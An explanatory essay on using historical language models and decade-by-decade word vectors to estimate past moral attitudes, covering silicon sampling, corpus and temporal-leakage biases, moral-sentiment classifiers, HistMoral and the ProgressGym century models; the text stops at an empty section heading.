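# Historical language models as stand-ins for past moral views

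## What a historical language model is and how it could stand in for past people

A historical language model is a program that predicts text and was trained on writing from a specific past period, either entirely or in the last stage of its training. The period might be London between 1800 and 1875, or the English-speaking world before 1930. In the last few years, psychologists, economists and historians have proposed questioning such models as if they were people of the period. Some of the questions are moral, such as whether divorce is wrong or whether women should vote. These researchers hope the answers will show something of what people thought about matters nobody asked them about.

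For most of history, nobody polled the public. Mass survey research in America began in the 1930s, according to *American Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s* (2006), when firms such as Gallup and Roper started monthly polls. George Gallup's institute published its first release in October 1935. By Gallup's account, it became well known about a year later, when it forecast Roosevelt's re-election from a more systematic sample than the millions of mailed-in ballots behind the *Literary Digest* poll. These early polls are hard to use, and problems with the data kept most scholars away for over sixty years. In *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s*, Berinsky, Powell and colleagues (2011) turned more than 400 of them, from 1936 to 1945, into usable files with corrective weights. The big international surveys of values began later still. The World Values Survey covers only a handful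 of decades, as *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* points out.

For earlier periods, researchers studying moral attitudes rely on traces people left behind. Michael Varnum, a psychologist at Arizona State University, listed the usual ones in an interview for Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?* They are records of marriage, divorce and crime, and the words people used in books, all of which he called indirect.

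The new tool has no settled name. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* notes that "historical language models" and "vintage LLMs" (large language models) are both in use. "Vintage" and "time-locked" suit the strict kind, whose makers used no material from after a stated date.

### What the model learns

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, based on the text so far. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" has a high probability after "Can you come" and "bananas" a low one, and changing "come" to "eat" reverses the two. To write a reply, the program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats.

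Multiplying the same probabilities word by word gives the likelihood of a whole sentence. In an invented example, a model gives "Divorce" a probability of 0.001 as an opening word, "is" a probability of 0.2 after that, and "wicked" 0.01 after "Divorce is". The product is two in a million. If "harmless" has a probability of 0.001 in the same place, "Divorce is harmless" is a tenth as likely, at two in ten million. Every further word shrinks the product, so researchers usually take logarithms and average them over the tokens, which lets them compare sentences of different lengths. Here the averages are about −4.4 for the "wicked" sentence and −5.1 for the "harmless" one, and an average closer to zero means a more likely sentence.

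This lets a researcher compare two moral statements without having the model answer a question. But the comparison only measures how well each wording fits the corpus, the collection of texts on which the model trained. "Divorce is wicked" might score well because many writers believed it, or because many repeated the phrase to attack it. A view that everybody shared might score badly because nobody wrote it down.

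Language models are trained in stages, and a period model depends heavily on which texts are used at each stage. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the program predicts each next token in the corpus. After each batch of predictions, it adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the true continuation slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as on an exam paper. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It makes the model's output more like those texts in content and manner, but leaves much of the effect of pretraining in place. Post-training turns the text predictor into something that answers questions and follows instructions, mostly by using sample exchanges and ratings of its replies. For an ordinary chatbot, these samples and ratings are modern, so the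 chatbot picks up modern manners. Making a model of 1913 conversational also requires sample conversations, which its developers have to find or write.

### Three ways to get a period voice

The easiest way to simulate a past person is to prompt a modern model to reply as one, such as a Boston schoolteacher of 1890. *Chrono-Sampling* develops this approach by simulating past survey respondents with a modern model, using techniques called "time-gating" and "Clio contexts" to limit its knowledge to a period. But an instruction doesn't remove what the model knows about later events. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare the modern model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot un-know the war that followed. Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* describes the usual result as "historical blur", output that has plausible details but doesn't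 fit its supposed date. Direct tests of prompting support this concern.

Fine-tuning a modern model on old texts goes further, since it changes the model's weights. In the same interview, Varnum described early efforts with medieval European texts, where the output included the wrong number of planets and the four humours of the body. Fine-tuning also takes fairly little compute, and the model keeps the fluency it gained from its huge modern corpus. But it keeps its modern knowledge too, so it may write like a physician of 1650 for several paragraphs and then mention germs.

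The third way is to pretrain a model only on old texts. Hayk Grigorian, a student, did this as a hobby with TimeCapsuleLLM, whose current version is trained on 90 gigabytes of text published in London between 1800 and 1875. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* found TimeCapsuleLLM's sample output not consistently coherent. Larger efforts followed, including the Ranke-4B models, which Göttlich and colleagues built at Zurich, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) counts Talkie among the largest so far. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1930.

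Only this approach offers a real knowledge cutoff, meaning that the training is supposed to include no text written after a certain date. Later material still gets in through misdated books, modern prefaces and post-training, a problem called temporal leakage. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) calls pretraining an "expensive, brute-force solution", and a researcher who wanted to study another society would have to train a new model from scratch. In this literature, an anachronism is any belief, norm, style or question that does not belong to the period, and the question in the essay's title is whether the two cheaper methods can ever avoid it.

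### The proposal of 2024 and the experiments behind it

The argument for treating such models as research subjects came from psychology. Varnum, Baumard, Atari and Gray (2024) proposed building populations of simulated participants from historical texts and giving them the surveys and experiments that psychologists use on living people. They made the proposal in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, an opinion piece in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In examples quoted by *Popular Science*, researchers might compare how far Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese cooperate in economic games, in which players typically share out or pool money, or study attitudes to gender roles among ancient Persians or medieval Europeans.

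Varnum also suggested using historical language models to test whether a sex difference found today existed in past societies. Surveys around the world show that men and women differ in how many sexual partners they would like. If the difference also appeared in societies that vanished centuries ago, he told Scientific American, one could be more confident that it belongs to human nature. He said that the idea was speculative and that he had no such model ready to run. He also said the first studies would probably reach back 100 or 150 years rather than to Rome, which is roughly what has happened.

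Two findings about ordinary models encouraged the group. First, Atari and others had shown that current models resemble Western, English-speaking populations in their psychology more than they resemble most of humanity, presumably because such people wrote most of the training text. Varnum took this as good news because a model trained on a different corpus should then show a different mentality. Second, models had repeatedly succeeded in simulating living participants. In the study he found most striking, the results of 70 large survey experiments on simulated people correlated at about 0.9 with the results from real people.

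The method behind these successes comes from Argyle and colleagues, who used GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. They turned the recorded answers of real participants in American election surveys into short first-person backstories, with details such as race, sex, age, ideology, party and churchgoing. Then they measured how probable the model made each candidate's name as the end of a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They named the technique silicon sampling. The internet texts behind GPT-3 over-represent some kinds of people, so its answers without a backstory are useless as a poll. But if the model has learned how a vote V depends on a background B, written P(V|B), a researcher can take the right mix of backgrounds, P(B), from a proper survey, and the combined answers should match the electorate.

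GPT-3's simulated presidential votes closely matched the votes people reported. The correlation between them (a tetrachoric correlation, which is designed for yes-or-no variables) was 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training text ended. Among strong partisans the correlation was at least 0.99 in all three elections, but among pure independents it was 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02. Each backstory named the person's party, which nearly determines how Americans vote, and the model had little else to go on when party gave no guidance. Argyle and colleagues took the results as a whole to show that a model validated in some domain can be used there "prior to or in the absence of human data".

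Both halves of this method lose something when applied to the dead. A model can learn P(V|B) only from what people of background B wrote, or from what others wrote about them. In the American case, the backgrounds came from a survey of real voters, which also provided the evidence that the answers were right.

The method's reputation has also slipped since 2024, at least among people who run surveys. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues for it and includes historical counterfactuals among its possible uses. A task force of the American pollsters' association was much more skeptical. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) rank simulated respondents as the riskiest of the core uses of AI they consider, call the evidence mixed, and say the answers may at best serve as proxies. They suspect that simulations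 are less accurate for populations that cost more to survey. If so, simulations of past people may be especially inaccurate, since the dead can't be surveyed at all.

Much of the criticism concerns the spread of simulated answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) summarizes several years of tests, which found that simulated samples vary too little, flatten or caricature groups, and get the correlations between attitudes wrong. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measured a related fault. They treated each real respondent as a point defined by 100 answers and measured the distance to the nearest simulated respondent. They then took the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the people the simulation matches worst, and divided it by the same measure among the real respondents.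 A score of 1 means the simulation covers people as well as a second human sample would, and higher scores are worse. On the American part of the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A crude generator that drew each answer separately, from the real shares for that question, scored 1.16, and a standard statistical model of the correlations scored 1.04.

The comparison is a little unfair, since the crude generator and the statistical model both had access to the human answers. Most of the six models were also small. Stronger models came close to the crude generator or beat it, though none matched the statistical model. The fault still matters a good deal for moral history. People in 1900 disagreed about divorce and drinking, as people do now, and a method that gets the average answer right but loses the dissenters would make the past look more unanimous than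 it was.

### From a belief to an answer

The most obvious objection, which Varnum and his colleagues raised in their PNAS paper, is that surviving texts are probably not a representative sample of the people of a period. Because elites produced most of these texts, "it could be hard to generalize from these models." Varnum added in the interview that for most of human history no one could read or write, and that few of the people who later could left anything that survives. The group suggested some corrections, including reweighting the models' answers for social class.

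Views can be lost or distorted at six steps between a past belief and a model's answer, and literacy is only the first. A laundress in 1870 might think it no sin to leave a violent husband, while a clergyman in the same street thinks it is. She writes nothing about it, but he writes a sermon. A publisher prints the sermon because sermons sell, and a library keeps it because bound volumes last longer than handbills. A century and a half later, a digitisation project scans it, and OCR (optical character recognition, the software that turns page images into text) gets most of the words right. Newer AI transcription makes fewer such errors but can insert present-day facts into old pages, which is why Talkie's makers used conventional OCR, according to *Time Machine Experiments*. Training then weights views by how much text expresses them, not by how many people held them. A three-volume treatise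 outweighs a letter to the editor, and a sermon that went through ten editions may count ten times unless someone removes the copies. Finally, the model's answer depends on post-training and on the wording of a question that the clergyman might have found very odd.

The losses do not cancel out, because they mostly skew the record in the same direction. Göttlich and colleagues report that a scholar named Ahmad warned, at a workshop they held in Zurich, that unequal survival, unequal digitisation and the dominance of a few languages lead these models to condense particular archives, including their colonial hierarchies. *Chronologic* (2026) also questions the later steps, because even a model trained only on old text blends many voices and may struggle to write from any one position within its period.

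A historical language model can be faithful to the texts of its period or to the people who lived then. It is faithful to the texts if its output expresses the same opinions as the period's writing, in roughly the same proportions, and includes nothing from later. A researcher can check this against period texts kept out of the training data. The model is faithful to the people if its answers match what the whole population thought, including those who left no writing. Held-out texts can't establish this, so the researcher needs evidence from outside the corpus, such as a poll, a vote or a petition.

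*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that training aims only at the first kind: the models capture the structure of surviving archives and "do not simulate past minds or populations". This is hard to dispute as a description of the training, but it leaves open how much the archives and the population differed on a given question. On some questions they may have differed very little. The direct way to find out is to compare a model's answers with poll results, which is possible only from 1935, when the polls start.

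## Moral change read from word vectors, 1800–1999

Before anyone trained a model of the past to answer questions, researchers looked for moral change in the wording of old books. The simplest way is to count words. *Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) charted how often 304 moral words and word stems appeared in Google Books, a collection of scanned library books, in each year from 1900 to 2007. Words for general morality, such as "good" and "evil", became rarer until about 1980 and then recovered. Words about harm and care became more common after 1980, and words about authority peaked in the late 1960s.

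The list came from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with several colleagues. The theory traces moral judgments to five quick intuitions that occur across cultures, each with a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. The companion Moral Foundations Dictionary sorts English words into these ten categories, with "compassion" under care and "brutality" under harm.

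Psychologists made the dictionary for living speakers, and even there it works unevenly. *MFTCXplain* (2025) describes a 2021 study in which the link between people's use of the dictionary's words and their answers to a moral questionnaire varied from one foundation to another. The problem gets worse over time. When Wheeler and colleagues split the fairness words at random into two halves, the halves tended to move in opposite directions across the century, when they should have risen and fallen together. Their reliability was −0.82, where 1 is perfect.

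Word vectors record which words appear near each other, so they come closer to showing what authors called "evil" than a word count, which shows only how often they used the word.

### A map of words for each decade

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word based on the words that appear near it in text. "Doctor" and "surgeon" both appear near "patient" and "wound", so they get similar lists. The numbers are coordinates that place each word in a space, usually of 300 dimensions, where words used in similar contexts lie close together.

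Most of the research in this area uses word vectors from Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky's *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016). Each vector is a list of numbers, which are random at the start of training. For each word in the text, the program predicts the four words on either side. It treats the chance of finding word c near word w as proportional to exp(w · c), where w · c is the sum from multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. When two words occur together, the program adjusts their numbers to make this sum larger. It also picks random words that weren't nearby and makes their sums smaller. To compare two finished vectors, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

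Hamilton and colleagues did this separately for every decade from the 1800s to the 1990s. Because each run starts at random, the map for the 1850s may come out rotated compared with the map for the 1860s, so their coordinates don't match even though the distances inside each map are fine. To correct this, they rotated each map, without stretching it, to fit its neighbour as closely as possible.

The method was checked against 28 known changes of meaning, such as the shift of "broadcast" from scattering seed to sending out signals. The vectors from the full English part of Google Books moved in the right direction every time. This is good evidence that the method tracks meaning, but it doesn't show whether the method also tracks moral opinion.

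### Sorting words into virtue and vice

*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, University of Toronto, 2019) uses the decade vectors to measure moral sentiment. A classifier takes a word and a decade and places the word at three levels: moral relevance (whether it belongs with moral words at all), polarity (virtue or vice), and category (one of the ten in the dictionary).

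The classifier learns each class from seed words, which serve as labelled examples. Dictionary words supply the moral classes. For the morally irrelevant class, the group used an equal number of words that modern raters had found neither pleasant nor unpleasant. It then averaged the vectors of the seed words in each class. The average is known as the centroid, and the probability that a word with vector q belongs to class c depends on its distance from that class's centroid m:

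p(c | q) = exp(−‖q − m_c‖) / Σ_k exp(−‖q − m_k‖)

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the classes at that level, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose vectors had two numbers instead of 300. The virtue words "kind" and "honest" lie at (−1, 4) and (1, 4), with a centroid at (0, 4). The vice words "cruel" and "treason" lie at (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a centroid at (3, 0). In an early decade, "duelling" lies at (0, 0), 4 units from the virtue centroid and 3 from the vice centroid. Its probability of being a vice is e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴), or 0.73. If "duelling" has moved to (1, 0) fifty years later, the distances are 4.12 and 2, and the probability rises to 0.89.

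The group used Hamilton's vectors from two collections. The Google Books set has about 850 billion tokens from 1800 to 1999. The Corpus of Historical American English, or COHA, has only about 410 million, but its makers balanced it by genre. To test the classifier, the group hid one seed word at a time, computed the centroids from the rest and checked whether the hidden word landed in the right class. With vectors from the 1990s, the centroid classifier scored as follows:

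| Level | Chance | Google Books | COHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Polarity | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Category (ten) | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Over all twenty decades of Google Books, the averages were 0.82, 0.89 and 0.64. So the dictionary's virtue words tend to appear in similar contexts in old books too, as do its vice words. But a classifier could pass this test perfectly and still be wrong about what people in 1830 thought of slavery.

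The comparisons with human judgments are weaker, and all of them use judgments from modern people. The classifier's polarity scores correlated at 0.43 with modern ratings of the pleasantness of about 12,000 words. The group also compared 1990s vectors with a 2013 Pew Research Center survey in which people in 40 countries judged eight topics, including divorce, gambling and abortion. The correlation was 0.43 for relevance and 0.48 for acceptability. Neither correlation is statistically significant by the usual test, which requires about 0.71 when there are only eight topics.

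The two historical examples look right at first sight. "Slavery" starts near the border between virtue and vice and drifts towards vice over two centuries, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moves towards virtue. In the group's illustration, its closest category is subversion in the 1800s, authority in the 1900s and fairness in the 1990s. This path is believable because democracy was once a threat to kings.

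But the movements are tiny. The paper plots them as log odds, the logarithm of the virtue probability divided by the vice probability, and both curves stay within about 0.05 of zero, which is a split of roughly 51 to 49. The classifier therefore doesn't rate slavery as much more like a vice than a virtue in any decade, presumably because most words lie almost equally far from both centroids in 300 dimensions. A curve's direction may mean something, but its height doesn't measure the share of people who disapproved. The downward slope for slavery is statistically significant, but its slope for moral relevance isn't (p = 0.17), so the method detected no clear change in how much slavery was treated as a moral issue over a period that included its abolition.

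The group also searched 10,000 common nouns for the largest changes. "Propaganda" moved fastest towards vice, and "abortion" moved fastest towards moral relevance. The group acknowledged that it had nothing to check these findings against.

### Concern for strangers and animals

Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, used the same vectors for a narrower question. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that the moral circle, the set of beings whose welfare people care about, has expanded over time. Leach and colleagues chose 84 words for members of that circle, 14 in each of six groups: family ("sister"), ingroup ("ally"), marginalized people ("pauper"), outgroup ("foreigner"), animals and the environment. For each word they computed

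score = average cosine with 18 concern words − average cosine with 11 indifference words

where the concern words include "care" and "sympathy" and the indifference words include "apathy" and "neglect". They then put the scores on a standard scale.

The scores rose from the 1830s to the 1990s (standardized slope 0.12, 95% CI 0.05 to 0.18). Scores for words about marginalized people rose faster than those for family and ingroup words, and by the 1990s they were level with the ingroup scores. The rise remained after controls for how often each word appeared and how positive the language around it was. The groups also ranked in a plausible order, with family words scoring highest on average (1.48) and outgroup words lowest (−0.49).

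Leach and colleagues call the trends "quite modest" and are tentative about reading them as changes in belief. That caution seems right, since some of the words are ambiguous. "Concerning" counts as an expression of concern, but in "laws concerning paupers" it only means "about". "Bear" counts as an animal, but it is also a verb, as in "bear burdens". Such errors may cancel out across 84 words, but only if writers used the unintended senses at a steady rate for 160 years.

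### Scoring the 1850s with associations from the 2010s

Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues present HistMoral, the most ambitious of these projects, in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (2026). It covers more than 20,000 words, names and phrases and goes back to the 1850s. It tries to estimate what people would have thought of in response to each one, rather than measuring its distance to seed words.

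The analysis starts with an experiment on living people. Between 2011 and 2018, participants saw a word and wrote down the first words they thought of. "Smoking", for instance, prompted "unhealthy", "addiction" and "bad". The dataset has 100 responses for each of 12,000 words. If M of a word's T responses are in the Moral Foundations Dictionary, its moral relevance is M/T. If P of those M responses are positive and N are negative, its polarity is (P − N)/(2T) + ½. A word with 40 moral responses out of 100, 10 positive and 30 negative, scores 0.40 on both relevance and polarity. That polarity is slightly negative, since the midpoint is 0.50.

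There are no experimental scores from 1860, so the team used a neural network to estimate them from text. Its inputs are a graph of which words stand next to each other in a given decade of COHA and an average vector for each word's uses in that decade, produced by BERT, a modern language model. The team trained the network on text from the 2000s, with the modern association scores as the right answers, and then ran it on earlier decades.

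On words the team had held back from training, the estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.67 for relevance (937 words) and 0.68 for polarity (843 words), accounting for about 45% of the variation in each. Across 117 categories of things, such as crimes, drugs and furniture, the rank correlation for relevance was 0.74. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 0.57 on the same task. These validation results are much better than those of the earlier work, but they again rely on comparisons with modern people.

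To test the scores on the past, the team checked whether they behaved as historians and psychologists would expect. Names of diseases scored far above random words, and political leaders scored above random first names. Countries and peoples scored higher on moral relevance and more negative in wartime than in peacetime, but the differences were very small (0.15 and 0.17 standard deviations). "Axis" peaked in the 1940s and again in the 2000s, when George W. Bush spoke of an "axis of evil". The disease scores were unrelated to how often the names appeared next to dictionary words, so simple proximity can't explain them. But the disease result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moral Foundations Theory counts physical contagion under sanctity. The measure will therefore tend to find moral content even in a plain report of an outbreak.

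The design also carries present-day knowledge into every decade. The associations, the training text and BERT all come from recent times, so the network learned how word use relates to moral feeling around 2010 and applies the same link to 1860. Modern chatbots fine-tuned on old books have the same problem, called temporal leakage. If Victorians moralized a subject in ways modern people don't, HistMoral could easily miss it.

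### The library changed as well

All of these methods depend on the mix of books, which changed over time. Scientific writing took up a growing share of the Google Books collection throughout the twentieth century. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, compared word frequencies between decades to find the words that contributed most to the differences. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the two largest contributors were the opening and closing parenthesis, and years, percentage signs and the word "data" also ranked high. In the 1960s, "Figure", as in the caption of a diagram, became more common than "figure".

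A growing share of scientific books in a collection can look like moral change. In a hypothetical case, 40% of the mentions of drink in popular books appear near a word like "sin", compared with 2% in scientific books. If scientific books supply a tenth of all mentions, the overall rate is about 36%. If they supply half, the rate falls to 21%, even though no writer of either kind has changed their mind. The decline of "good" and "evil" that Wheeler and colleagues found up to 1980 may partly reflect such a shift, since they used the full English collection.

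Each book also appears in the collection only once, so a bestseller counts no more than a book nobody read. Prolific authors therefore count for more. Upton Sinclair published eleven novels about a hero named Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and in the fiction collection "Lanny" appears more often than "Hitler" during most of the Second World War. The earliest decades also contain scanning errors, because printers around 1800 used a long s that scanning software reads as an f. This turns "same" into "fame" and would turn "sin" into "fin".

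Pechenick and colleagues concluded that their findings put in doubt "the vast majority of existing claims drawn from the Google Books corpus", except those based on the 2012 version of the fiction collection. The earlier version, despite its label, was full of medical journals. In 2021 Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald, in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, made a similar objection to a study that had found a recent surge in distorted thinking in books.

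Later researchers have handled the problem in several ways. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (2018) compared changes before and after 1900, when the scientific share began to grow, and found no significant difference. Others use COHA, which has a fixed balance of genres. HistMoral uses it for its long time series, and *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* uses it alongside Google Books. But COHA is about 2,000 times smaller than Google Books, and the accuracy of Xie's classifier on the ten categories drops from 0.59 to 0.40 with COHA.

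Leach and colleagues repeated their analysis on both fiction and COHA and got a slope of 0.13 each time, almost the same as before. Scientific books are therefore unlikely to have created the whole trend. But many words were too rare in these smaller collections, so the repeat covered only 38 of the 84 words and left out the indifference words. The group with the steepest rise, words for marginalized people, kept only three of its 14 words ("native", "jew" and "woman"). Balancing genres also doesn't add the views of people who never published a book.

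### When the measuring words move

The seed words have also changed in meaning. In *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2024) traced the dictionary's words through the decade vectors and found that 396 of about 1,930 had moved markedly towards morality in meaning since 1800. In the 1800s "discrimination" meant telling things apart, such as one fruit from another. The neighbours of "worth" in the 1900s were currencies like rubles and livres, and by the 1950s they included "dignity". They point out that earlier studies, including Xie's, assumed that moral words keep their meaning.

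Neither way of dealing with this is satisfactory. If researchers recompute the centroids for each decade, the early ones include words that weren't yet moral, and a topic may seem to move when only the centroid did. If they fix the centroids in the 1990s, as the 2024 paper does, they avoid this problem, but the score then measures how close an old usage comes to modern morality. It barely detects moral ideas that have since died out or whose vocabulary has. Fixed centroids suit the paper's own question, how today's moral words got their meanings, but they make a history of moral opinion anachronistic.

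The topic word can shift in meaning in the same way. In the supplement to their paper, Xie and colleagues show "gay" gaining moral relevance over two centuries. The word meant "spirited" in the 1800s and came to refer to homosexuality in the 1930s, so the early part of the curve does not measure what Victorians thought of homosexuality.

### Association is not approval

Even with a perfect corpus and words whose meanings never changed, a word vector wouldn't separate writers who held a view from those who attacked it. The likelihood of a sentence has the same limitation. "Slavery is no sin" ties "slavery" to "sin" almost as firmly as "slavery is a sin" does. A slaveholder who wrote that attacking slavery was robbery and treason would also have moved the word's vector towards vice. The drop around the 1860s could mean that more writers condemned slavery, that more argued about it, or that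 they wrote about a war.

Inferring moral views from how close two word vectors are can mislead badly. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study in which Rodman trained vectors on 3,105 *New York Times* articles with "equality" in the headline. "Social" and "equality" were close together in 1855 and moved apart over the next hundred years, because "social equality" had served as a euphemism in discussions of racial segregation and that use was fading. Someone who took closeness as support would wrongly conclude that New Yorkers had lost interest in social equality.

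HistMoral reports a similar result for shop prices. Earlier experiments had found that people will pay less for things they consider immoral. In the *New York Times* from 1987 to 2007, Ramezani and colleagues found instead that a product's price tended to rise when its moral score became more negative (r = −0.14). They went back to the articles and found reports that discussed price rises in moral terms, including coverage of contaminated meat in 2005. They offer this as one of several possible explanations. If it is correct, the score for beef reflected news about beef rather than a view that eating it was wrong.

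A more troubling example from Xie's list of changing words is "Jew", which gained moral relevance over the two centuries and was closest to the category of degradation. Antisemitic books would produce that result, but so might books that described the degradation of Jews by others. The vector can't show which kind of book produced it, which is what a historian of prejudice most needs to know.

*The Moral Choice Machine* uses a related method that works with whole questions. It uses templates such as "Should I trust…?" to rank actions from most to least acceptable according to a collection of texts. "Divorce my wife" ranked 28th in books from the 1700s and 123rd in books from the 1800s, one place below "kill people". It is hard to believe that opinion on divorce fell so far in a century. The same table ranks "travel to United States" 25th in books from 1510 to 1699, well ahead of "go to church",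 although the country did not exist until 1776.

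## ProgressGym: one fine-tuned model for each century

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a language model for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Unlike word vectors, which show which words appear together, these models can answer questions. The researchers gave them all the same moral questionnaire and compared the results.

Qiu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Peking University, worried that chatbots would feed current opinions back to the public until moral change slowed or stopped, which they call value lock-in. The ratings used in a chatbot's post-training reflect present-day opinion, and many people then turn to chatbots for advice, schoolwork and company. A chatbot trained on the opinions of 1700 would presumably have defended slavery to anyone who asked. In *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, a funding appeal that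 raised no money, Qiu argued that permanent lock-in would be about as bad as human extinction and could happen even with the models available at the time.

The group's remedy is to train AI systems to keep their values in step with human moral change, or slightly ahead of it. Testing such training requires a record of real changes in values, so the group turned to history. In the slides for *ProgressGym*, the PKU-Alignment team compares it to OpenAI Gym, a set of standard practice tasks for learning programs. In ProgressGym, an AI passes through nine centuries, and the century models stand in for the humans it meets.

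### Thirty-eight gigabytes, mostly law

The corpus is 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, from four digital libraries. Qiu and colleagues list the number of documents from each library and their average length. Multiplying the two gives the shares in the last column.

| Library | Documents | Average characters | Years | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile of Law | 1,752,484 | 15,146 | 1710–2022 | 69% |
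| Early English Books Online | 60,221 | 115,688 | 1473–1865 | 18% |
| Internet Archive | 13,319 | 314,328 | 1770–2010 | 11% |
| Project Gutenberg | 3,130 | 309,769 | 1221–2011 | 3% |

Project Gutenberg, where volunteers post out-of-copyright books, is the only source for text from before 1473. The training text also includes early printed books from 1473 on, legal and administrative records from 1710, and Library of Congress books, obtained through the Internet Archive, from 1770. The centuries therefore differ in genre as well as date, much as the decades of Google Books do.

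This makes trends in the corpus hard to interpret. The group had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate sample passages for traits such as religion and liberalism, then trained a statistical model to extend the ratings to the rest. Religion peaks in the sixteenth century and drops sharply after the seventeenth, which Qiu and colleagues link to the Reformation and the Enlightenment. But legal texts enter the corpus at the same time as the drop, and they usually contain less religion than sermons. The researchers acknowledge in general terms that changes in the mix of sources may bias the results.

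The early texts are also less medieval than their dates suggest. PKU-Alignment's *ProgressGym-HistText*, the page where the team posted the corpus, previews ten thirteenth-century entries. Five are by the Icelandic historian Snorri Sturluson, filed under 1221, and five are by Thomas Aquinas, filed under 1254. All ten are later translations, eight into English and two into Finnish, and one of the Finnish volumes is an abridgement from Norwegian, according to its title page. So the "thirteenth-century" model was trained on wording that translators chose centuries later. Reprints cause a smaller error of the same kind; for example, a school edition of Lord Kames's *Elements of Criticism* appears under 1831, although Kames died in 1782.

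The group then ran the texts through Mistral-7B, a small modern language model, with instructions to repair scanning errors and translate old English and foreign languages into modern English. One sample, dated 1491 and about helping a dying person, begins "When one of the lucky ones shall die". "Lucky" is an odd word for someone on a deathbed, and the phrase is probably a misreading of an older one for a person likely to die. The clean-up also missed some texts, since the posted corpus still includes Finnish.

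The group started with the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. For each century, they trained a copy of each version on up to 3 gigabytes of that century's text. They call this continued pretraining, but it is fine-tuning in the usual sense, because Llama 3 had already been pretrained on modern text. They then used a short round of post-training to teach the copies to answer questions. With nine centuries and two sizes, there are 18 models. The release page for *ProgressGym* offers 36 because it includes each one before and after post-training.

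### Nineteen numbers per model

The questionnaire began with 1,868 questions. Some are dilemmas from MoralChoice, an earlier test of language models. Others come from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which is based on the same theory as the dictionary used in the word-vector studies, and from the Integrated Worldview Framework, a survey tool tried out in the Netherlands and the United States. The group expanded the set to 5,104 questions by rewording existing ones and generating similar ones, then sorted them into 19 dimensions.

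| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Basic morality | Do not kill, cause pain, disable, deprive of freedom, deprive of pleasure |
| Social morality | Do not deceive, cheat, break promises, break the law; do your duty |
| Values | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity |
| Views | Traditional, modern, post-modern, integrated |

In one dilemma, the reader is a student who missed a graded assignment and can either accept the situation or blame a family tragedy and ask to repeat the work. The program presents each question in several forms, because a language model's answer often changes with the wording. It averages the probability of one designated answer over the forms and adds the result to the matching dimension. This gives each model a list of 19 numbers, its value vector. The group compares two vectors by their cosine, as the word-vector studies do.

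In an invented example with only three dimensions (not deceiving, respect for authority and the traditional worldview), a thirteenth-century model scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.8) and a twenty-first-century model scores (0.9, 0.5, 0.3). Multiplying the matching scores and adding the products gives 0.81 + 0.30 + 0.24 = 1.35. The lengths of the two vectors are √1.81 and √1.15, which multiply to about 1.44. The cosine is 1.35/1.44, or about 0.94.

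That looks like close agreement, even though the score for the traditional worldview has fallen from 0.8 to 0.3. Probabilities are never negative, so vectors made of them point in roughly the same direction and their cosines tend to be close to 1. A model that answered at random would score (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and its cosine with the thirteenth-century model would be 0.99. Cosine also ignores the overall size of the scores. Halving the thirteenth-century scores to (0.45, 0.3, 0.4) gives a model that breaks the rule against deceiving more often than it keeps it, but its cosine with the original is exactly 1.

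Differences between centuries can therefore look very small on this measure even when they matter. The group rescaled the cosines in later charts, which makes small differences easier to see but doesn't help with the other problem.

### What the century models answered

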